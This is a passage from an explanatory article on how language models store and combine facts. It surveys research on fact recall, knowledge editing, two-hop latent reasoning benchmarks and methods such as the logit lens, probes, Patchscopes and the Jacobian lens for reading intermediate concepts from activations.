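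score(t) ≈ u_t · c₁ + u_t · c₂ + u_t · c₃ + …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the components' outputs at the final position and u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for t. One can read off how much each component raises or lowers each candidate answer.

For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of contribution to the model's output. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of the building's attributes, whether or not they answer the prompt. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads attend to both words. MLP layers at the final position also raise the logits of many countries without favouring the right one.

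The following invented scores show how such contributions can produce the right answer. The table leaves out the mixed heads.

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.5 | **3.0** | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Relation heads | 1.8 | 0.2 | **2.0** | 1.9 |
| MLP layers | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | **1.5** |
| Sum | **5.6** | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

On their own, the three parts would produce "Rome", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" isn't the top answer in any of them, but it scores fairly high in all three. If these were the only four candidates, softmax would give "Italy" a probability of about 76%.

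Individual components make errors on real prompts. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". The study used only a few handwritten prompts, and it counted a prompt as correct if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Its description of the relation heads may not hold for larger models, where preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject.

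Recall by addition is harder to explain briefly, because no single component in the table "retrieves" Italy. Some researchers therefore look for a set of components that works together. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues removed connections between heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Medium one by one, keeping only those whose removal noticeably hurt the prediction. With less than 10% of the network left, the right answer was still among the top ten predictions for 73% of the facts used to find these circuits, compared with 98% in the full model. The drop varied widely by type of fact, from none for capital cities to a fall from 100% to 20% for the colour of the inside of a fruit.

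Chughtai and colleagues also point out that these mechanisms work in one direction, so a head that extracts "Italy" from "Colosseum" doesn't help extract "Colosseum" from "Italy". They see this as a partial, still indirect explanation of the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to answer questions about B with A. The direction also matters for the spider question, because the first hop has to go from webs to spiders, while a model may have learned from many texts that spiders spin webs.

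### Is the place where tracing finds a fact the best place to edit it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could install a false answer at each of those layers. If facts are easiest to overwrite where they are stored, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

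Tracing results did not predict editing success in GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation for causal tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. They tested other editing methods too, including ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

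In Hase and colleagues' interpretation, tracing finds where activations carry information about a fact, while an edit's success depends on where an intervention can best change the output. Since each layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token.

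In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism of causal tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding the mechanism doesn't help with editing. They argue that tracing favours components that affect the output, such as the heads that extract an attribute, and that editing those can leave the stored fact in place. They looked instead for the MLP layers that add the attribute to the subject's vector. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and selected the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to replace, for example, basketball with golf.

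In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits were more robust than edits guided by causal tracing, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The old answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions. It also returned more slowly, or not at all, when the researchers retrained the edited model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Choosing a good location may therefore matter more for making an edit last than for getting the model to give the new answer once.

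Wang and Veitch (2025) argue in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that even a successful edit is weak evidence about location. They devised a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and in their example, edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. Guo and colleagues partly meet this objection by comparing their layers with randomly chosen ones. Their claim rests on the difference between locations and on tests of how durable the edits were.

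### Backup routes and learned features

A model might have several ways to recall the same fact, which would explain some of the disagreement. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for these alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, testing each model on 2,000 prompts it answered correctly. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

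They first copied the vector at Merkel's name from one layer into all later layers, which stopped any further processing there. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" showed where the necessary processing at the name ended. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for layers that the model could skip. The vector for Merkel passed only through the selected layers, while the skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer remained "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

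Most facts needed several layers, but not always consecutive ones. A third of Llama's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search could go deeper, it found a different working route for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at any stage the computation needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. They also caution that the deeper routes appeared under intervention, and that the models may not use them normally.

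The same study tried to decode the subject's full name from its vector along these routes. For multi-token names, this worked on only 12.9% of Llama's main routes and 9.1% of Qwen's. An attribute can evidently be available even when a decoder finds no recognisable name.

Other recent work concerns which units inside a layer to examine. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a vector space that corresponds to a recognisable property. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case of recall in which an MLP could combine features of the name at the token "Jordan" and add facts about the person. An attention head would then carry those facts to the end of the prompt. Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so features overlap across many neurons, which is called superposition.

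Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a larger set of features, are a common response to this overlap. Yet the older key-value view compares fairly well with them in interpretability, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Sometimes, too, a few neurons matter a great deal. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) varied the questions about an entity to locate small sets of early-layer neurons that often serve as an access point to the model's knowledge of it. The paper found such neurons for many entities but not all, and they may not be the only access point.

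### When a second lookup has to follow

The prompt "The number of legs on a spider is" contains the word "spider", so the early MLP layers can start processing it immediately. If the prompt mentions only an animal that spins webs, the model first has to form a vector that represents a spider.

Suppose a model has ten layers, and the MLPs that add facts about spiders are in layers 3 and 4. If the spider representation is ready after layer 2, these MLPs can add "eight legs". If it is ready only after layer 6, they have already run, and a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. The model could then store both facts and still fail, unless it had a second copy of the spider facts in a later layer or some other route to the answer. Writing out "spider" would also solve the problem, because the new token would pass through all ten layers.

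*Too Late to Recall* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in models that answer questions about images. When the input is text, early MLP layers at the tokens of an entity's name take part in recall. In LLaVA-style models, which are built on text models, the paper found this activity only in middle-to-late layers at the final positions. It hypothesizes that the image models cannot properly use the early MLPs their text models rely on.

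The severity of the time limit for text depends on how much knowledge later layers can supply. In Llama and Qwen, processing at the subject finished early enough on average to leave many layers for a second lookup, but for some facts it continued to layer 15 or even 20. When the model identifies the bridge entity late, the deeper backup routes could still allow the second lookup, provided that the model uses them without an experimenter's intervention.

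## How can a test separate combining two facts from guessing or memorising the answer?

A model can get the spider question wrong because it lacks one of the two facts, or because it has both and fails to combine them. To measure failures of combination, a test has to leave out the questions where a fact is missing. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 and called their measure the compositionality gap: of the questions whose single facts a model can state, the share that it still answers wrongly. Latent composability is the share of those same questions that the model answers correctly without writing any steps. In a test that forbids written steps, the two add up to 100%:

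latent composability = (questions with both facts known and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both facts known)

compositionality gap = 1 − latent composability

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites Press and colleagues' finding that the compositionality gap persists in models of up to 175 billion parameters. Other papers use the term more loosely. For example, *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy.

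Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions like "The currency of the country where the painter Anna Holm was born is". The model can recall both facts for 600 of them and answers 180 of these correctly, so its latent composability is 30% and its compositionality gap is 70%. If it gets none of the other 400 questions right, its plain accuracy is 18%.

Some of the 180 correct answers may be guesses. One check is to remove the first subject and have the model complete "The currency of the country where the painter was born is". If it still produces the right answer, say "the euro", it didn't need to know which painter the question was about. In this example that happens for 100 of the 600 questions, including 80 of the 180 the model originally answered correctly.

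| Questions with both facts known | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer even without the subject | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| No right answer without the subject | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| All | 180 | 420 | 600 | 30% |

Excluding all the guessable questions, including the 20 that the model got wrong with the name in place, leaves 100 successes out of 500, or 20%. Discarding only the 80 suspicious successes and still dividing by 600 would give 16.7%, which is too low because it counts every guessable question as a failure.

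The 20% is also not a corrected score for all 600 questions, because the model may well have worked out the painter's country for some of the 80, and the check can't show whether it did.

### Right answers that skip the bridge

Besides guessing, a model can memorise the answer from a training document that states the composed fact outright. For example, an article about Stevie Wonder's mother might call her the mother of the man who sang "Superstition", and a model that has stored this sentence can answer without combining two facts. To control for this, researchers can search the training documents for texts that contain both the first subject and the final answer, and drop the question if they find any.

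The same search can also find a weaker link, where the subject and the answer often appear together but no document states how they are connected. It can miss documents that use another name for the subject, and only someone with access to the training data can run it. Karmim and colleagues point out that the developers of proprietary models do not disclose their training data.

Without that access, a researcher can ask for combinations that hardly anyone would have written about. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from around the start of 2026, Greenblatt asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A researcher can also teach the model invented facts, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fail to combine two invented facts and succeed only when one of the two is natural.

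Some relations make one answer likely whatever the subject is, as with the euro. Besides removing the subject, researchers can choose relations with many possible answers. Greenblatt designed his questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same limit to the intermediate results. A model can also answer correctly by copying part of a name, as when a question starts from the Bank of Ireland and the answer is "Ireland".

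A model may also write the bridge entity before it answers. If it continues "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula", it has only a one-hop question left to answer when it reaches "Lula". Greenblatt therefore accepts only replies that begin with the answer.

This control is harder to enforce on models that reason by default. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply, marked as wrong every response that came back with reasoning, and limited replies to 20 tokens. He still estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

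Finally, a question that seems to need two hops can need only one. Greenblatt gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?". The phrase "17th US president" appears so often next to the name Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. Greenblatt tried to exclude such phrases. The spider question may have the same problem because "the animal that spins webs" is close to a dictionary definition of a spider, so a correct "8" is weaker evidence of two separate lookups than a correct answer about Tesla and the elements.

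### Checking the single facts more than once

A test can also include questions whose facts the model doesn't really know. If the model states a fact correctly only by luck and then fails the two-hop question, the test wrongly records a failure to combine facts. Yu and colleagues count a question only if the model states each fact consistently across several paraphrases and answers each sub-question correctly. In their tests of open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the paraphrase requirement removed 15–44% of the questions that passed the sub-question check, and overall failure rates fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

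Their benchmark covers dates and the order of events, and its simplest questions ask which of two things came first, such as the telephone or flight. The model has to combine two facts, but no bridge entity leads from one to the other. Three models knew the single facts about equally well (88–90% on the paraphrase test), but their results on these questions differed widely: Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19.

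Those samples are small, so a model with a true failure rate of almost 20% could still show no failures in 17 questions. DeepHermes-3 got roughly half of its questions right, as random guessing would, so its ten correct answers may not involve any comparison of dates. When Yu and colleagues let the models reason in writing, the failure rate on their benchmark fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier level.

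Three models had no post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave consistent answers on less than 15% of the single facts, and fewer than five questions at any chain length met the requirements, so these models contributed little to the comparison. A looser test would have counted their errors as failures to combine facts.

### SOCRATES

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a test set designed to control for shortcuts. One example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

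The example also shows why controls are necessary. Johansson is an American actress, and many texts must mention her together with the United States, so a model could produce the right country without working out the year. The United States has also hosted the Summer Olympics several times, which makes it a good guess even with her name removed.

Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first subject and answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose relations and facts to reduce shortcuts, and removed cases where a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match. They then reported latent composability, a measure that does not penalise a model for facts it doesn't know.

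The questions left after these exclusions are probably about less familiar links, because famous subjects appear in text with almost everything connected to them. A model could therefore do better on everyday questions than on SOCRATES, partly through shortcuts and partly because it recalls well-known facts more easily.

The best models reached a latent composability of 80% when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. So even when a model knew both the year someone was born and the relevant fact about that year, it connected them about once in twenty attempts.

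An average over such different types is not very informative, because it depends on the mix of questions. A model that achieved both figures would score 42.5% on a test where half the questions had a country as the bridge and half had a year, but 72.5% if nine out of ten had a country. The same caution applies to any single figure for "two-hop reasoning", including the newer ones below.

The models did considerably better when they wrote out a chain of thought. Part of this gain may come from easier recall of the single facts, as in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. But recall is unlikely to account for all of it, because composability includes only facts that the model has already shown it can recall.

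Models do much better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity in the models' activations, and found it more often for the types of question with higher composability. This suggests that the trouble with years starts in the first hop, where the model often does not produce the year in a recognisable form. It does not explain why a model would produce a country more readily. The training text is an obvious place to look for a reason, because Yang and colleagues also observed latent multi-hop reasoning emerging during pretraining.

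Karmim and colleagues controlled all of their models' training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these people's biographies. For one group of people, the training text contained only single facts. The models correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about this group, but only 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

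For the other group, Karmim and colleagues added two-hop statements to the training text in nine combinations of formats. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of this group and tested them on the rest. Statements that left out the bridge raised accuracy to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and to 71% when written in a compact notation similar to fact triples. The best combination reached 76%. Statements that named the bridge did not help on their own (2%) but helped slightly when combined with the others. None of the formats helped with the first group, where accuracy stayed at 1–2%.

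If the same holds for large models, countries may make better bridges because people more often write about things through a country than through a year. Karmim and colleagues did not test this idea; all their bridges were people, and their models had at most 774 million parameters. They also leave open whether related facts appearing together in ordinary long documents could have the same effect as their two-hop statements.

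### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of Greenblatt's questions link facts through a number, such as an age or an atomic number, which is used to get a year or a position in a list, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without filler, which is irrelevant text placed after the question. The filler here is the numbers from 1 to 300.

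| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Filler contains no intermediate result, so these answers still count as latent. But it gives the model more positions at which to work on the question in parallel, although each position still passes through the same number of layers. Scores with and without filler therefore measure somewhat different abilities, and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% should not be compared with another model's score without filler.

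The table also shows plain accuracy, not latent composability. The two measures should differ little for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so its errors on the two-hop questions must be mostly failures to combine facts. It still did worse on those questions than the older Opus 4. For Gemini 3 Pro, some of the wrong answers could reflect missing facts.

Scores depended heavily on which facts the questions used. On a subset of facts that Greenblatt considered better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, almost closing the gap. He tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling facts about award winners, which the subset left out.

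Some of the difference between 5% on year bridges in SOCRATES and 60% on Greenblatt's questions that run through numbers is probably progress, given how poorly GPT-4 did on Greenblatt's questions. But the two test sets use different facts, and Greenblatt relied on unlikely combinations and a low guessing rate, whereas Yang and colleagues excluded questions over possible co-occurrence in training.

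Greenblatt also tested recalling several facts separately from recalling them in sequence. In one test, a model had to recall two numbers and add them, for example the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. It can look up both at the same time. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. In a second test, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires one more lookup after the addition. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

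Another of his tests removed the need for recall by putting tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt, so the model could find each step by matching text. When the question and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The model could therefore chain facts when it didn't have to recall them.

This was not true of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues put invented facts about kinship, places and numbers in its prompt, and it answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. It got the main question wrong in 28 of those 36, according to the breakdown by topic, although the paper's overall figure of 88.9% would mean 32.

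A newer and less formal test, in Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani had seen early reports that Astra did surprisingly well without written reasoning, and he suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the test problems. He ruled this out by writing 24 new prompts in September 2026. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on both models and told them to give the final answer immediately.

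Four of the prompts form a ladder. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The longer ones describe Belgrade indirectly, as the farthest-downstream capital on a river, and then describe the river indirectly too. Each row adds one step to the row above it:

| The question starts from | Astra | Sol |
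|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three.

Subramani's main control is to use new questions, which rules out a memorised question and answer but not a guess. Surnames mostly have between four and ten letters, so a model that understands only the end of the question has about seven elements to choose from. Luck could account for some of Sol's 30% and Astra's 20%, and running the prompts without "Belgrade" or "Einstein" would show how much. Luck can't explain scores of 62 to 100%, unless the model happens to favour the right element. Subramani concedes that Astra may answer some of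 the questions without computing every step.

The other doubt is whether Astra wrote reasoning that users can't see. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response, and Subramani adds that a model with hidden reasoning should not have failed the harder questions so often. Both points are reasonable, but the token count comes from OpenAI itself. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and…* mentions rumours that Astra has a hidden chain of thought.

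He also discusses the idea that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once before predicting a token. Subramani thinks looping could explain the results. A model that identifies Belgrade late in the first pass could still use the early layers in the next pass to look up its airport, so it would be less likely to run out of layers for the second lookup. Raschka, however, refers to "architecture rumors", and Subramani notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than recurrence.

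### What accuracy does not reveal about the mechanism

In the painter example, the final figure was 100 correct answers out of 500. The model may have worked out the painter's country in all 100 cases, or in only 60, with the other 40 coming from a direct association between painter and currency, learned from documents that the search missed. Accuracy is 20% either way. Each control removes one known shortcut, but none shows whether the model worked out the country.

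In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the best model recalled nearly all the single facts and scored 76% on two-hop questions about people who were absent from its fine-tuning data. It scored only 1% on two-hop questions about people whose training text contained only single facts. A general procedure for combining facts should have worked for both groups, so they conclude that the model had learned associations tied to particular people. The first group's results alone would have suggested that the model had learned to combine facts. The evidence against this came from comparing the groups, which is possible only if researchers control the training data.

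A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, since either hop may have failed. Exact-match scoring also does not distinguish nearly right answers from other errors. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six recalled numbers, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically close to 300. A model that had recalled none of the numbers could hardly come that close, yet exact match would mark most of these answers wrong.

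A model's errors can sometimes be more informative than its correct answers. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Tesla died a year earlier than he did. If it computes his age at death and then looks up the element with that atomic number, it should name the element one place before the correct one. If it only associates Tesla with some element, there is no reason to expect that particular error. A pattern of such errors over many questions would be evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate number, though it would not show where in the network that number is.

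## How can the intermediate fact be read from the model's activations?

If a model identifies the spider on its way to "8", the vectors it computes between prompt and answer should contain some trace of the spider. Those vectors have thousands of unlabeled coordinates, so researchers need a way to translate them into words. The available methods make different assumptions about how a model encodes a concept in its middle layers, and each can produce a convincing "spider" for reasons other than the model having identified one.

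### The logit lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes concepts the way the last one does. It therefore applies the unembedding step, which normally follows the last layer, to a vector h from an earlier one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The result is a list of tokens ranked by the probability the model would give them if the remaining layers added nothing. Geva and colleagues found "quarterback" in GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana this way. For the spider prompt, one would compute such a list at every layer, for both "webs" and the final "is", and look for "spider" in each list.

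*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial with a small replication, used a variant of the prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. Halfway through the model, the lens gave continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is informative because it would be an odd next word after "has".

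An invented example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, the first giving the score for "spider" and the second the score for "table", and these are the only words in the vocabulary. A middle layer encodes a spider as (0, 3), and later layers move the 3 into the first coordinate before the model uses it. The logit lens (leaving out the rescaling by norm) gives "table" a probability of 95%, because the lens treats the middle layer's second coordinate as the score for "table" when it actually encodes the spider.

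Errors of this kind are most likely in early layers, which are furthest from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the logit lens is unreliable in those layers, is biased towards certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Even when the readout is correct, the model may not have computed the intermediate fact. Activation vectors carry many associations at once, so "spider" may appear merely because the prompt mentions webs. Telling these cases apart requires comparing prompts that share the cue but ask for different things.

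### TwoHopFact: comparing readouts across 45,595 prompts

Yang and colleagues made such comparisons in their 2024 paper, the source of the "Superstition" example. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, pairs each of 45,595 two-hop prompts with the one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. The prompts cover 52 types of composition, such as the mother of a song's singer or the birthplace of a novel's author. They tested the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which were released in 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

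To measure the first hop, they used the logit lens at the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'":

entity recall(h) = log of the lens probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out who sang "Superstition", the score for Stevie Wonder's name should be higher with the original description. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

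Replacing the relation is the stricter test because both prompts then contain "Superstition", so a mere association between the song and the singer raises both scores. The test may be too strict for some types. Where a capital identifies the country, for example, the replacements include phrases like "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital", which may well raise the score for Croatia too.

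The second hop needs a different test, because the lens score shows only that the name is present. Yang and colleagues asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let p₂ and p₁ be the model's next-token probabilities for the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and let H be cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree:

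consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

The test for the second hop finds the small change to h that would raise entity recall fastest, then checks whether moving h in that direction raises or lowers consistency. A rise counts as a success. The model's answer doesn't have to be correct. If the model wrongly gives "Anna" as the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, it can still succeed if the change shifts its answer to the two-hop prompt towards "Anna".

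The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each test at the best layer. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, subject replaced | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The first hop became more frequent as model size increased, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models. Models released since then answer many more two-hop questions, so the lack of increase in the second hop may be specific to LLaMA-2 or to this way of measuring it.

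Both tests count only the direction of a change. A name that rises from 20,000th to 15,000th place among the tokens passes the first test, even though it is still far from the top of the list. To check that the entity recall score is meaningful, Yang and colleagues cut the prompt off after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'," where a writer might insert the singer's name. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, raising the score usually made the model more likely to continue with that name.

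In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when the subject was replaced, and 38% did when the relation was replaced. Both rates are above the 25% expected by chance, but chance is a weak comparison. If 71% of prompts pass one test and 64% pass the other, about 45% will pass both even if the two results are unrelated. The combined figure therefore adds little evidence that the model completed both hops on the same prompts.

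The results also differ widely between types, which the averages do not show. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed what Yang and colleagues call relatively strong evidence of both hops when the subject was replaced, and 9 did when the relation was replaced. In the abstract, they report a pathway used in more than 80% of the prompts for certain types, but the threshold for both hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8). One type, the national anthem of a country identified by its capital, passed this threshold in all three models with either replacement, at rates of 66–82%.

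The tests check only one route, through one layer at one position, but a model may combine the facts elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore regard their results as a possible lower bound.

### Trained probes

A linear probe doesn't assume that the layers share a code. A researcher collects activations from prompts that involve a spider and from prompts that involve other animals, then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

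P(spider) = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier for correct answers and Guo and colleagues' classifiers for athletes' sports were probes of this kind.

A probe can learn to do the task itself. If all the spider prompts in the training set mention webs, a probe can achieve perfect accuracy by detecting "webs". Worse, a vector might contain "spins" and "webs" as separate features that the model never connects. A probe that adds them up would then predict "spider", making the first hop even though the model had not.

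One control is to divide the animals into two arbitrary groups and train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. The model has no reason to encode this division, so a probe that still succeeds must have learned it from the training labels. Another is to vary the cues. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built probes from prompts that imply the same hidden concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. For a spider, one prompt could mention webs and another the creature that frightened Little Miss Muffet. The probe is a difference between two averages:

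w_spider = mean of h over the spider prompts − mean of h over all concepts

This makes it harder for a single cue to dominate. But a probe still tests only for the concepts its builder chose. If the model's intermediate answer were "scorpion", a probe for "spider" would give a low score without showing that the model had represented a scorpion instead.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens covers the whole vocabulary, as the logit lens does, but first applies a translation fitted separately for each layer:

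tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A · h + b))

Training chooses the matrix A and the vector b, without using labels, so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The lens predicts that output better than the logit lens does.

This is the wrong goal for finding a hidden intermediate step. A lens scored on predicting "8" does best by displaying "8" as early as possible, even in a layer where the model is still identifying the animal. Gurnee and colleagues report that this tends to happen. On a prompt with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, while "Mars" appeared only in some layers and at lower ranks.

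They also found that in the early layers the matrix A changed almost nothing, and that the improvement over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every prompt. A plausible word from an early layer may therefore reflect what models usually output next rather than the particular prompt. Both findings come from the developers of a competing lens, who also chose the prompts, but the first follows quite directly from how the tuned lens is trained.

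### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses the model itself to translate an activation into text. A researcher runs the spider prompt and saves the vector at "webs" from a middle layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, the target prompt, such as "apple → apple; Monday → Monday; x →", and replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one. If the model continues with "spider", the saved vector presumably represented the spider.

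The method assumes that the model can interpret a vector outside its original context. It can produce a name of any length, such as "Stevie Wonder", and a different target prompt can elicit a description instead. Gurnee and colleagues count it among the most expressive approaches, along with methods that train a second model to put activations into words. They warn that these approaches need more compute and may produce text that has no basis in the activation.

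The target prompt can also supply the answer. Given "x is an eight-legged animal that spins webs, also known as a", the model would write "spider" whatever vector the researcher inserted. The researcher could detect this by inserting a vector from a prompt about cows, because the model would still write "spider".

That control does not rule out a subtler error. The saved vector may contain only "animal" and "spins webs", and the remaining layers may turn these into "spider" while processing the target prompt. In that case, the model made the first hop during the readout, and the result does not show whether it also did so while answering the original question.

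### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also translates each layer into the coordinates of the last, but the translation comes from measuring what the model does with a vector, and not from training a predictor. Suppose one changes the vector at some layer and position very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the alteration is approximately a matrix times the change, and this matrix is the Jacobian, ∂h_final/∂h_layer. The J-lens uses its average:

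J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

The average E runs over positions in the text, over the current and all later output positions, and over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text with 128 tokens each. Every layer has its own J. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

In the example with two coordinates, J would capture how later layers move the second coordinate into the first. Applying J turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), which changes the readout from 95% "table" to 95% "spider".

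Averaging the Jacobian over many texts matters because a single prompt mixes a vector's general effect on what the model is likely to say with the model's particular use of it in that prompt. On the spider prompt, the later layers use the spider vector to produce a number, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone could translate the vector into "8". In most other texts, a spider vector has no particular connection with eight but does make the model more likely to say "spider". Averaging keeps this general effect and largely removes the special use. The exact number of texts seems less important. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from as few as 10 sequences already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more sequences improved it modestly.

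On the original spider prompt, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. *J-Space* also applied it to its variant of the prompt in Gemma. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and "spider" concepts led the list at layers 22–24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. (Whether such layers reveal the order of the hops is a separate question.)

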